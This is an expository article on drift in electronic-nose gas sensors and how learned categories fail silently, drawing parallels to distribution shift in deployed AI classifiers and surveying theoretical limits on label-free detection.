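# Electronic Nose Drift and the Silent Failure of Learned Perceptual Categories in Deployed AI

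## Electronic noses, learned categories and drift

An electronic nose identifies smells using an array of gas sensors and a trained classifier. Each sensor responds to many gases, and the classifier is a program that names the smell from the pattern of responses. Researchers have tried electronic noses on spoiling fish and milk, infected wounds and the air around landfill sites. They could be cheaper and quicker than gas chromatography, a standard laboratory method that separates a sample into its component chemicals before measuring them.

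The main weakness of electronic noses is drift, a gradual change in a sensor's response to the same input under the same conditions. The classifier keeps applying categories it learned when the sensors were new, and eventually those categories no longer fit the readings. This is often a silent failure, meaning that the instrument still labels every sample without reporting an error, raising an alarm or lowering its stated confidence.

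AI systems that classify images or sounds have a related problem when the data they receive in use stop resembling their training data. Sensor researchers have worked on drift since the early 1990s. They can pass a known gas over the sensors and measure how much the output has changed, but many AI engineers lack a comparable test.

### How a tin-dioxide sensor works

Most electronic noses use metal-oxide sensors, which are heated semiconductor films whose electrical resistance changes when gases react on their surface. Tin dioxide is the most common material. According to Di Carlo and Falasconi's *Drift Correction Methods for Gas Chemical Sensors in Artificial Olfaction Systems*, the Japanese company Figaro Engineering began selling tin-dioxide sensors in 1968.

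The film consists of small touching grains, and electric current has to pass from one to the next. A heater holds the film at a temperature between 200 and 500 °C. At that temperature, oxygen from the air sticks to (adsorbs onto) the grains and traps electrons that would otherwise carry current. This leaves each grain with an outer layer that is short of electrons, which the current must cross wherever grains touch. The film's resistance in clean air is therefore high, and this resistance is the sensor's baseline.

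When a reducing gas such as ethanol, carbon monoxide, acetone or ammonia reaches the surface, it reacts with the adsorbed oxygen. This releases the trapped electrons back into the grain and lowers the resistance. Oxidising gases such as nitrogen dioxide and ozone raise it. The size of the change depends on the gas, its concentration, the temperature and the fine structure of the film.

*A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* (2026) gives this account, and most of the field works with it, but the details are less settled than the review suggests. *Tin Oxide Based Hybrid Nanostructures for Efficient Gas Sensing* treats electron trapping as central but describes the exact mechanism as still controversial. The dispute matters little for drift, because in every version the signal comes from chemistry on a surface, and any change to the surface changes the signal.

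Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, describe what a measurement looks like on a commercial instrument. Theirs had 62 tin-dioxide nanowires, which the instrument excites with ultraviolet light. Each measurement took 20 minutes. Clean compressed air passed over the sensors to set the baseline, then air from above a liquid sample, then clean air again to flush the surface. One of the numbers they computed for each sensor was the relative difference:

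(R_sample − R_baseline) / R_baseline

where R is the resistance at each stage. A classifier works on numbers like this one.

### Why it takes an array

A single sensor delivers a single number, and many gases can produce it. Hierlemann and Gutierrez-Osuna (2008), in *Higher-Order Chemical Sensing*, reproduce a model of the metal-oxide response which, for one gas, comes down to

R = R₀ (1 + (A·C)^m)^(−β)

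Here R₀ is the resistance in clean air, C is the concentration of the gas, and A is the sensor's sensitivity to it. The constants m and β come from fitting the model to measurements. If m is the same for two gases, the reading depends only on the product A·C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor has a sensitivity of 2 to ethanol and 1 to carbon monoxide. Sensitivity times concentration is then 100 for both 50 parts per million of ethanol and 100 parts per million of carbon monoxide, so both gases produce the same resistance, and measuring it more precisely will not distinguish them.

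Chemists cannot easily build a sensor that responds to one gas alone. Hierlemann and Gutierrez-Osuna explain that high selectivity typically requires strong binding between the gas and the sensor's surface, but a sensor needs weak binding to recover fully for the next sample. Most sensors are therefore only partially selective. When a sensor is used alone and another gas distorts its reading, the operator has no evidence that anything is wrong. Water vapour can cause this kind of error. In the experiments of *Bidimensional Engineered Amorphous a-SnO2 Interfaces*, it lowered the resistance of a tin-oxide film at 100 °C, as did the toxic gas hydrogen sulphide.

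Suppose there is a second sensor, with a sensitivity of 1 to ethanol and 3 to carbon monoxide. The ethanol sample then gives the pair of products (100, 50) and the carbon monoxide sample gives (100, 300), so the two can be told apart even though neither sensor is selective.

More sensors allow more patterns. *Engineering Aspects of Olfaction* (2013) calculates that n kinds of receptor in a biological nose, each with m distinguishable levels, allow m^n patterns. The same arithmetic applies to electronic noses, so three sensors with ten levels each would allow a thousand. Real arrays produce far fewer because noise blurs the levels and sensors made of similar materials respond alike. An extra sensor helps only if it adds information the others lack. Arrays usually have 4 to 16 sensors.

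Krishna Persaud and George Dodd built the first well-known electronic nose at the University of Warwick in 1982, using three metal-oxide sensors. They wanted to test whether an animal's nose could make fine distinctions without a specialised receptor for each smell. Their array did tell simple and complex odours apart. The term "electronic nose" was in print by 1987, according to Di Carlo and Falasconi. The definition people usually quote, from Julian Gardner and Philip Bartlett in 1988, requires an array of partly specific chemical sensors and a pattern-recognition system that can recognise simple or complex odours. Commercial instruments followed in the early 1990s.

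Hierlemann and Gutierrez-Osuna object to the name "electronic nose" because the instruments' response patterns mostly do not match what people smell, and no instrument has anything like the range of an animal's nose. Each instrument works on the application its designers tuned it for. The objection is fair, and it is relevant to any claim that an instrument "recognises" an odour.

The classifier identifies each sample. To train it, engineers expose the array to known samples and record the responses. Each response is a point in a space with one dimension per reading, and training divides this space into regions. One simple method averages the training points for each gas and assigns any new sample to the gas with the nearest average. The learned category "ethanol" is then the region of sensor readings that the classifier labels as ethanol.

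Di Carlo, Falasconi and colleagues (2011), in *Increasing pattern recognition accuracy for chemical sensing by evolutionary based drift compensation*, describe a standard classifier as a function that maps every possible set of readings to one of the classes in the training set. A sample of a gas that was not in the training set therefore still receives one of the existing labels, unless the engineers add a separate test for unfamiliar samples.

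The other feature is that a learned category contains whatever separated the labelled examples, which may not be the smell. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, found an example in a public set of 18,000 wind-tunnel recordings of ten gases. The original team had recorded the gases in batches, often weeks apart, and the sensors' baselines had drifted in between. Dennler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the first tenth of a second of each recording, about 20 seconds before any gas was released. It identified the gas correctly 94.3% of the time because it had, in effect, learned when each recording was made. Subtracting the opening baseline from each recording, the standard remedy, reduced accuracy at the start to chance, but five seconds in, still well before the gas was released, accuracy was clearly above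 chance again.

### What drift is and where it comes from

People who work on sensors agree that drift is slow change but disagree about which slow changes count. Hierlemann and Gutierrez-Osuna accept only two causes in the strict sense, ageing of the sensor and poisoning of its surface. Definitions in measurement reference works differ on whether the effects of the surroundings count. JCGM's *instrumental drift*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, excludes any effect of a recognised "influence quantity", a condition such as humidity that affects the reading but is not what is being measured. Electropedia's *drift* (2001), an entry in an international dictionary of electrical terms, excludes only changes in what is being measured. If a damp week pushed a reading up, that would be drift under Electropedia's definition but not under JCGM's.

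Wörner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. First-order drift is the gradual ageing and poisoning of the sensor material. Second-order drift comes from uncontrolled variation in experimental conditions, such as temperature or humidity. "Order" refers to the kind of cause, not the size of the effect.

Sensors age even without exposure to harmful gases. The heat that makes the film reactive also makes its grains slowly merge and grow, which leaves less surface for gases to react on. Repeated heating and cooling can crack the film. Manufacturers add particles of a catalyst such as platinum or palladium to speed up the reactions, and these particles clump together. The wiring can also cause drift. Di Carlo and Falasconi describe tests at Brescia in which the platinum contacts on top of one kind of tin-dioxide film eroded, and the drift had a characteristic time of about 85 days. Thickening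 the contacts from 500 to 900 nanometres lengthened that to about 130 days, so part of the drift that had looked chemical depended on the thickness of the metal.

Poisoning is a loss or change of response that occurs when a substance, typically a sulphur compound or a silicone vapour, binds to the sensor's surface. It differs from "data poisoning" in AI, which means deliberate tampering with training data. Some poisons come off slowly. Where the binding is irreversible, Di Carlo and Falasconi advise replacing the sensor, since no later calculation can correct for the damage.

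Humidity changes the readings faster and in both directions. Water competes with other gases for places on the sensor's surface and shifts the baseline, and humidity varies from hour to hour as well as from season to season. Temperature matters less for a sensor with its own heater, though large swings in the surroundings still affect it. Both are easy to measure. *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues* (2018) points out that an engineer can put a humidity or temperature sensor beside the array and use its reading to correct the others. No comparable gauge exists for the age of a film or the sulphur on it.

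Separating first-order from second-order drift takes a controlled experiment, and Wörner and colleagues came close to running one. For a year they kept the humidity around their sensors between 69.5% and 81.7% and the temperature between about 38 and 43 °C, and they flushed the array with clean air for a day before each session. Each sensor's baseline varied by roughly 0.4% to 1.2% within a day (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) and by 26% to 41% over the whole year. Conditions were not perfectly constant, so some of the yearly variation may be second-order drift, but ageing and poisoning more likely caused most of it. There was almost no correlation between how steady a sensor was within a day and how steady it was over the year.

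Other slow effects can be mistaken for drift. Vapour condenses in the tubing, the instrument warms up slowly, traces of a strong sample affect the next reading, or the samples degrade. Good experimental design deals with most of these, for instance by presenting the gases in random order.

### How drift breaks a category

*A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* notes that the sensors in a single array drift at different rates and in different directions, which distorts the pattern of their responses. If every sensor lost the same share of its sensitivity, the ratios between sensors would stay the same, and a classifier that used only those ratios could keep working.

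In the two-sensor example, ethanol gave (100, 50) in training and carbon monoxide gave (100, 300). Suppose poisoning later cuts the second sensor's sensitivity to a sixth, while the first sensor is unchanged. The same carbon monoxide sample now gives (100, 50), exactly the pattern the classifier learned as ethanol. The classifier will label the sample ethanol as confidently as it labelled real ethanol before the drift, and nothing about the reading will look abnormal.

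Di Carlo and colleagues report that an electronic nose's readings tend to drift in a preferred direction, following a roughly straight line over days or weeks and a curve over longer periods. In some cases, drift makes a trained classifier useless within weeks or a few months. The remedy is to recalibrate the system by refitting the relation between its readings and known samples.

### The same problem in a hospital

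A hospital might use an image classifier to look for tumours in scans. To build it, developers give a neural network many thousands of scans that doctors have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels. "Tumour" is a learned category in the same sense as "ethanol", but the space has one dimension per pixel. The hospital then runs the network with its weights fixed.

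Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Write x for the input (the scan) and y for the class (tumour or no tumour). The training data follow some joint probability p(x, y), which one can split up in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

where p(y|x) is the probability of a class given an input, and p(x|y) the reverse. The shift can enter through different parts of this formula, and statisticians distinguish three forms.

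In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between input and class stays the same. For example, a hospital might begin to scan older patients, whose tissue looks different on average, but any given image would still warrant the same diagnosis.

In label shift, the frequencies of the classes change, but each class looks the same as before. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. Where one patient in ten has a tumour, two-thirds of the classifier's flags are right. If the hospital moves the same scanner and network to a screening programme where one person in a hundred has a tumour, only about 15% of the classifier's flags are right.

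In concept drift, the relationship between input and class changes. Pathologists might redraw the line between benign and malignant growths, so that an image classed as malignant last year is now classed as benign. The term is easily confused with "sensor drift", but in concept drift the correct answer changes.

*A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* correctly describes sensor drift as a source of distribution shift but doesn't specify which form. That depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the gas in the air, nothing has shifted, because carbon monoxide is still carbon monoxide. But the classifier receives only the sensor readings, and drift changes those. When the readings for one gas move into the region of another, as in the poisoned example, drift also changes the relationship between readings and gases, because (100, 50) used to mean ethanol and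 can now mean carbon monoxide. Electronic noses are also subject to label shift. For example, a nose that checks milk will test more spoiled samples in a hot summer, whatever the state of its sensors.

### How far the comparison goes

The trained categories in electronic noses and deployed AI are closely parallel. In both cases, someone fixes the categories using one set of data, and the system then applies them to new readings while the sensors and their surroundings keep changing. *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues* lists things that invalidate a calibration: the sensors drift, the surroundings change, the composition of the samples changes, or somebody replaces a sensor. With little change, the same list would apply to AI in a hospital.

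The analogy between electronic noses and deployed AI does not hold for ageing, because a frozen model does not wear out. Given the same stored image, the same weights will produce the same answer in five years, apart from trivial rounding differences between computers. The scanner or camera can change, as can the world it records, and the model itself changes when its makers update it. Dirt on a camera lens is comparable to contamination of a gas sensor. An update is more like fitting a new sensor. It takes effect all at once and can reach every hospital on the same day, whereas sensor arrays deteriorate separately, each according to its own history.

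If the hospital re-runs last year's test images through the frozen network, the score will be the same even if the scanner has changed since, because stored images bypass the scanner. To test the whole system, the hospital has to scan a reference sample (an input whose right answer is already known), just as testing an electronic nose requires exposing its sensors to a known gas.

The other big difference is in the reference samples. A laboratory can buy a cylinder of carbon monoxide in air with a certificate that states the concentration and its uncertainty. Nobody sells an equivalent reference sample for tumours. The closest substitute is a biopsy, which takes time, covers only the patients whom doctors chose to test, and is occasionally wrong.

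The chemists' advantage holds only for pure gases and simple mixtures. Di Carlo and colleagues warn that the right calibration gas depends heavily on the application, especially for arrays of many correlated sensors, and that a full recalibration takes a large number of samples, some of them hard to get. An electronic nose trained to recognise "spoiled fish" has no reference gas for that category either, but a laboratory can at least count the bacteria in the fish. Many AI systems lack even that check, because a category such as "offensive remark" rests only on the judgement of people who often disagree.

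## What theory says can be detected without known samples

Reference samples are often costly or unavailable, so engineers would like to use ordinary inputs and outputs to detect drift. A label-free monitor checks only a system's inputs, internal activity or outputs, without knowing the right answers. It can often detect that the inputs have changed, but it generally cannot establish whether the answers are still right without an assumption about how the change came about.

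### How confidence in a wrong answer can rise

Take a nose with two sensors and two gases. A standard dose of ethanol gives the readings (2, 1), and a standard dose of ammonia gives (1, 2). The classifier computes

P(ethanol) = sigmoid(3(x₁ − x₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two readings, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The classifier assigns the remaining probability to ammonia. With new sensors, it labels both gases correctly with 0.95 confidence.

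Now let sensor 1 lose sensitivity while sensor 2 stays healthy:

| Sensitivity lost by sensor 1 | Reading for ethanol | Label given to ethanol | Confidence in that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (2, 1) | ethanol | 0.95 |
| 60% | (0.8, 1) | ammonia | 0.65 |
| 80% | (0.4, 1) | ammonia | 0.86 |
| 90% | (0.2, 1) | ammonia | 0.92 |

The label flips when the loss passes 50%, where the two readings are equal. Further damage then raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, because x₁ − x₂ keeps moving away from zero. If sensor 1 fails completely, the classifier labels ethanol as ammonia with a confidence of 0.95, the same as for real ammonia with a healthy nose.

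The classifier labels the ammonia samples correctly throughout, and its confidence in them rises above 0.99. If half the samples are ethanol and half ammonia, the average confidence starts at 0.95, falls to 0.74 when sensor 1 has lost half its sensitivity, and returns to 0.96 when it has lost 90%. By then the classifier mislabels every ethanol sample. An operator who logged the average every day would see the dip, but would miss it by comparing only the first and last weeks.

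If every dose is standard, monitoring the raw readings would work better here, because a reading of (0.2, 1) never occurred in training. But doses vary in the field. Half a dose of ammonia produces a reading of (0.5, 1), and so does a full dose of ethanol once sensor 1 has lost 75% of its sensitivity. If the nose must handle weak samples, the monitor can't flag (0.5, 1) as abnormal.

### A weak sensor or less gas

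The same ambiguity affects a single sensor. Suppose, as a simplification, that

reading = sensitivity × concentration

and that a sensor with a sensitivity of 0.2 per part per million has been reading 2 in air with 10 parts per million of carbon monoxide. One morning it reads 1. Either the sensor has lost half its sensitivity or the air holds half as much gas, and the reading is the same in both cases.

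One reference sample shows whether the sensor, the gas concentration, or both changed. The operator exposes the sensor to 10 parts per million from a certified cylinder. If it reads 2, its sensitivity has not changed and the air held 5 parts per million. If it reads 1, the sensor has lost half its sensitivity and the gas concentration did not change. If it reads 1.5, both changed. The sensitivity is now 0.15 per part per million, so the air held about 6.7 parts per million.

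Collecting more ordinary readings doesn't help, because doubling every sensitivity and halving every concentration gives the same data. Adding sensors helps only partly. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Blind Gain and Phase Calibration* (2015) studies how to recover unknown sensor gains (sensitivities) and unknown signals together when only their products are available. Even if the signals have a known simple structure, the solution is unique only "up to scaling", which leaves one common factor undetermined. An engineer may therefore be able to tell that sensor 1 has weakened relative to sensor 2, but not that both have weakened together. In sensor networks, engineers often resolve this by treating one sensor, or the average of all the sensors, as correct.

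The missing factor does not affect a classifier that uses only ratios, but it is dangerous for a gas alarm with a fixed threshold, because the alarm stays silent whether the air is clean or the sensor is weakening.

### Categories that trade places

Suppose a technician services the two-sensor nose and swaps the two sensors' connections by mistake. Ethanol now reads (1, 2) and ammonia reads (2, 1). If the two gases are equally common, half the readings are (2, 1) both before and after the service. The pooled data look the same, but the nose now mislabels every reading with a confidence of 0.95.

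If 70% of the samples are ethanol, the mistake lowers the share of (2, 1) readings from 70% to 30%. But a nose that was working correctly would record the same fall if ammonia samples had become more common.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that any label-free statistic is a function of the inputs, so its distribution stays the same if the input distribution does. In a fixed system, this applies to confidence, a network's internal activity and disagreement between models, because they all depend only on the input. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a closely related result for models that rank company shares. When only the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, no statistic built from a fixed predictor's error scores can detect the change better than chance.

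The same paper, however, cites earlier work showing that general-purpose detectors exist, under broad conditions, for changes in the inputs themselves. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives the usual names, "virtual drift" for a change in p(x) and "real drift", or concept drift, for a change in p(y|x).

Virtual drift may do no harm. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, simulated a forecaster who predicts one quantity, y, from another, x. The average of x jumped from 0 to 20 and the average of y from 0 to 10, so far that the old and new data formed separate clusters. The jump followed the existing relationship between x and y, so the forecasts stayed valid and just as precise. A monitor that checked whether each outcome was typical for its input did not react to this jump, but it did react to a much smaller one, to 2 for both averages, which broke the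 relationship.

That monitor had access to the true outcomes. A label-free monitor that tracked only x would have produced a stronger alarm signal for the harmless jump than for the harmful one.

### The impossibility proofs

Engineers facing drift want to repair the classifier or at least know how accurate it still is. There are impossibility results for both.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, dealt with repair. In domain adaptation, a learning algorithm receives labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled inputs from the new ones, and has to produce a classifier for the new conditions. They examined three assumptions that researchers commonly make:

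- Covariate shift: p(y|x) is the same in the old and new conditions.
- Similar inputs: the old and new inputs have nearly the same distribution, as far as the chosen family of classifiers can distinguish them.
- Low joint error: some single classifier h in the family does well in both conditions, so that λ = min over h of [Err_old(h) + Err_new(h)] is small.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and low joint error together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. If we assume only covariate shift and one of these conditions, then for every algorithm and sample size there is a task on which, with probability at least 1/2, the algorithm's error is at least 1/2, no better than a coin flip. This result requires only mild conditions on the family of classifiers. For covariate shift with similar inputs, for example, the family only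 has to be simple compared with the number of possible inputs.

The proof for that pair uses closely spaced points along a line. The labelled examples sit on the odd-numbered points and all belong to class 0, while the new inputs sit on the even-numbered points. Because the points alternate, the two sets of inputs look almost identical. The even-numbered points could all belong to class 0 or all belong to class 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, since no point occurs in both sets. The algorithm receives the same data either way, and the errors of any classifier it produces add up to 1 across the two cases, so the error is 1/2 or more in at least one of them.

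One could add the assumption that nature rarely alternates like this and that neighbouring readings usually mean the same gas, but drift can break it. In the two-sensor example, (0.5, 1) meant dilute ammonia when the sensors were new and means ethanol after sensor 1 has lost 75% of its sensitivity. No classifier that uses only the readings can classify (0.5, 1) correctly in both periods, so the joint error is no longer low. An engineer can measure the similarity of the inputs from unlabelled data, but measuring λ requires labels because it includes the error in the new conditions.

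Ben-David and colleagues also examined re-weighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. They constructed two tasks that have the same old examples and new inputs and differ only in the right answers for the new inputs. Re-weighting reduces the error from 1 to nearly 0 on one task and raises it from 0 to nearly 1 on the other.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that estimating an existing classifier's accuracy on new data is in general no easier than repairing the classifier. Suppose one knows the old joint distribution p(x, y) and the new input distribution p(x) perfectly. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on the new data is identifiable (meaning that the known distributions fit only one value) if and only if they also fit only one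 new p(y|x). If two versions of p(y|x) fit equally well, a classifier could pick, wherever they differ, a class that the first version makes less likely than the second does. Its error would then be higher under the first version, and unlabelled data cannot show which version is true.

It follows that no estimator works for every kind of shift. The hospital from the previous section shows how much an estimate can depend on which shift is assumed. Its network flags 90% of tumours and 5% of healthy patients, and one patient in ten has a tumour, so it flags 13.5% of scans. Suppose the flag rate falls to 5.85%, and treat the flag as the only input. The hospital's unlabelled data then fit both label shift and covariate shift. Under label shift, one patient in a hundred now has a tumour and about 15% of the flags are right. Under covariate shift, five patients in a hundred have a tumour and two-thirds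 of the flags are right, as before.

Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves. They state that the two assumptions give different error estimates for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because the estimates are equal when the classes are mirror images and the classifier cuts midway between them, but the impossibility result does not depend on it. They also propose an estimator and acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts too.

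Garg and colleagues and Ben-David and colleagues reach different conclusions about covariate shift because they assume different amounts of data. Garg and colleagues count it among the assumptions that make accuracy identifiable, provided the new inputs fall within the range of the old ones, but they assume perfect knowledge of the old distribution, which would take unlimited examples. Ben-David and colleagues allow any finite number of examples and found the assumption nearly useless. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the total sample needed grows without bound as the number of possible inputs grows. Assuming covariate shift is therefore useful when the input is a single flag, but much less so when it is a million-pixel image.

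### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended these limits to classifiers that report uncertainty by returning a prediction set, a list of labels that should contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proved that a method without labels from the new conditions can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible shift only if, in the worst case, its sets contain on average at least 90% of all the labels. For an electronic nose trained on ten gases, that means an average of at least nine gases per set.

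Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, require the guarantee to hold for each class separately, so that good results on common classes cannot hide failures on rare ones. They also construct two scenarios with identical unlabelled data. A label-free method returns the same prediction sets in both, so sets large enough to be safe in one scenario are needlessly large in the other.

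They then calculated how many labelled samples from the new conditions would solve the problem. For K classes, the total grows in proportion to K log K, and halving the permitted error in the cut-offs quadruples it. Their procedure also needs a minimum number of samples before it can exclude any class. By their formula, guaranteeing 90% for every class with 95% confidence takes at least 42 labelled samples of each gas for a nose trained on two gases, and 57 of each for a nose trained on ten. A laboratory with gas cylinders could collect that many, but a hospital might wait a long time for 42 confirmed cases of a rare tumour.

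Another approach, testable learning with distribution shift, compares the new inputs with the old and either rejects the new data or returns a classifier with a proof that its error is nearly as low as possible. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms of this kind, but the error they guarantee still depends on λ. When the technician swaps the sensors, the pooled inputs are unchanged, so the test passes. Any classifier that is right before the swap is wrong after it, so λ equals 1. The guarantee still holds, but it puts no useful limit on the error.

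*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects rejecting a whole data set with a finer scheme in which the classifier abstains on individual inputs. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) derives sharper guarantees from a new measure of the achievable error. Neither approach could detect the swapped sensors, because the data are the same before and after the swap.

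### What added assumptions buy

The impossibility proofs treat every world that fits the data as possible, but real sensors behave in more limited ways. Han and colleagues point out that each assumption linking the old conditions to the new rules out some of these worlds, and enough assumptions leave only one answer. Unlabelled data can sometimes refute such an assumption but cannot fully confirm it, so the support has to come from knowledge of the sensor or the site. For example, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm that provably detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under stated assumptions about the shift.

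**Fixed error rates.** If the classifier's error rates for each class stay the same and only the frequencies of the classes move, unlabelled data reveal the overall error. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves this for a population made up of several groups. For the hospital, the share of patients with a tumour is

(flag rate − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

which gives 1% when the flag rate is 5.85%. The overall error is then 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5%.

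This assumption is risky for a system that may be drifting, because drift changes those error rates. Suppose that one patient in ten still has a tumour, but the scanner has deteriorated and the network now catches only 13.5% of tumours. The flag rate is again 5.85%, so someone using the formula would wrongly conclude that the network is healthy and that fewer patients have tumours.

Under **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. The new error rate can then be estimated by averaging the old errors again, weighting each old example by how much more or less common its input has become. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends this method to cases where only some of the old examples have labels, as when doctors order biopsies for some patients but not others. It gives more weight to labelled examples of a kind that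 rarely receives a label. The covariate shift assumption fits a change in the patients better than a change in the scanner.

**Fixed class frequencies.** If the operator knows that 70% of samples are ethanol and that this will not change, then the larger cluster of readings is ethanol, wherever it has moved. This exposes the swapped sensors, but it fails if the gases are equally common, because the clusters are then the same size. For the single sensor, if the average concentration at a site is stable from year to year, a slow fall in the average reading suggests that the sensor has drifted.

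**Smooth change.** Suppose sensor 1 loses one percentage point of its original sensitivity each day. Its reading for a standard dose of ethanol then falls by only 0.02 a day, so an engineer can track the change by shifting the centre of each category slightly every day towards the nearest readings. After 90 days, ethanol reads (0.2, 1) and ammonia reads (0.1, 2). The original boundary between the categories is now in the wrong place, but the readings still differ enough to tell the gases apart easily.

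The method needs an unbroken record of readings. If the nose is stored unused for those 90 days, the engineer would mislabel the reading (0.2, 1) as ammonia, because it is closer to ammonia's old centre than to ethanol's. Sudden sensor poisoning would cause the same error.

If drift moves the readings of every gas along the same known line, the classifier can ignore differences along that line. For example, when only sensor 1 drifts, the classifier can use sensor 2 alone and call any reading above 1.5 ammonia, even after sensor 1 has failed. But with only one sensor, it mistakes a double dose of ethanol for ammonia.

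When drift has a shared cause, a reference sample of one gas can also help correct readings of other gases. If an engineer uses reference ethanol to find that sensor 1 has lost 60% of its sensitivity, they can correct its ammonia readings by the same factor without buying any ammonia. However, the preferred direction of drift that Di Carlo and colleagues observed in real arrays gradually changes over longer periods, so a single measurement of it is valid only for a limited time.

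**Redundant sensors.** *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) proves that a model's error can be estimated without labels from three views of the same input. The views must be conditionally independent, meaning that once the true class is known, an error in one doesn't help predict errors in the others. As long as this condition holds, the new data can differ greatly from the training data.

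A simple case shows how this works. Three small noses sample the same air, and each one labels it as ethanol or ammonia. Each nose is equally accurate on both gases. Write a for a nose's accuracy and b = 2a − 1 for its advantage over guessing. For any two noses,

b₁ × b₂ = 2 × (share of samples on which they agree) − 1

Suppose noses 1 and 2 agree on 74% of samples, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The products of their advantages are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so b₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. Nose 1 therefore has an advantage of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%. Two noses would not be enough, because an agreement of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, and also 98% and 75%.

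The square root can also be −0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 10%. This is the swapped-category problem again, and Steinhardt and Liang note that unlabelled data cannot rule it out. One has to assume that the classifier is still better than chance.

Conditional independence is hard to guarantee because, for example, damp air can disturb all three noses at once. Steinhardt and Liang show that the method can work despite this kind of dependence if one splits the classes more finely, for instance into "ethanol in damp air" and "ethanol in dry air", provided the views can distinguish the finer classes well enough.

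Networks of cheap sensors rely on a similar idea. *Distributed Blind Calibration via Output Synchronization in Lossy Sensor Networks* (2013) proposes an algorithm that brings the sensors' corrected gains and offsets into agreement, on the assumption that neighbouring sensors should read nearly the same. But sensors that agree can all be wrong. If one silicone vapour poisons three noses in the same way, they will agree on every sample, and the calculation above will give each of them an accuracy of 100%.

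## Laboratory experiments on poisoned sensors

Siloxanes, small molecules in which oxygen atoms link silicon atoms, are a common hazard for gas sensors. Silicone sealants, cosmetics, cleaning agents and plastic parts give them off. According to Rüffer, Hoehne and Bühler (2018), in *New Digital Metal-Oxide (MOx) Sensor Platform*, siloxanes are the most abundant volatile organic compounds people emit, because of products such as antiperspirants.

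Laboratories often test sensors with hexamethyldisiloxane, or HMDSO. *Towards Low Temperature Operation of Catalytic Gas Sensors* (Lyu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes it as stable up to 300 °C. On a hotter surface it decomposes and leaves silica, which does not evaporate and blocks the sites where oxygen and other gases would react. The tin-dioxide sensor described below was poisoned at 300 °C, so the limit is approximate.

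### Catalytic bead detectors

Catalytic bead detectors, which warn of flammable gas, are a simple example of how poisoning can go unnoticed, although they have no trained classifier and so are not electronic noses. Each detector contains two small ceramic beads, which platinum elements usually heat to more than 450 °C. One bead carries a catalyst such as palladium, on which flammable gas burns even when there is too little of it to ignite in the air. The heat raises the resistance of that bead's platinum. The other bead has no catalyst, and a circuit measures the difference in resistance between the two. Changes in airflow or air temperature affect both beads and largely cancel out.

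In clean air nothing burns on either bead, so the detector reads zero. If silica has sealed the catalyst, nothing burns in flammable gas either, and the detector reads zero even in air with 5% methane, which is enough to explode. The wiring and heaters still work, so the electronics detect no fault. ICS Schneider, an instrument supplier, warns that a poisoned detector can start normally and show a steady zero.

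The poisoning can also progress for a long time without affecting the readings. In 1973, Firth, Jones and Jones, in *Flammable Gas Detectors*, gave the detector's signal as

V = K · D · ΔH · C

where C is the concentration of the gas, D measures how fast it diffuses through air, ΔH is the heat it releases when it burns, and K is a constant. The amount of catalyst does not appear in the formula because a good bead has more than it needs. It burns all the gas that reaches it, and diffusion limits how much that is.

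Suppose, as an invented example, that a new bead has five times the catalyst area it needs. Silica can cover 80% of it without changing the signal, and even a test with a known gas would show nothing wrong. By the time silica covers 90%, the bead burns only about half the gas it should. Firth and colleagues warn that a detector can run in a vapour that poisons it for "some considerable time" before the effect shows, and advise frequent checks with known gas wherever silicones are present.

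They also found that a hotter bead resists poisoning better because it needs less of its catalyst, leaving more in reserve. Lyu and colleagues instead propose running the bead at 300 °C or below so that less silica forms. Their prototype, with gold–palladium particles on cobalt oxide, detected 0.1% methane at 250 °C. Both approaches make sense because heat increases the spare catalyst but also speeds up the decomposition of siloxanes.

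### Selective loss of response

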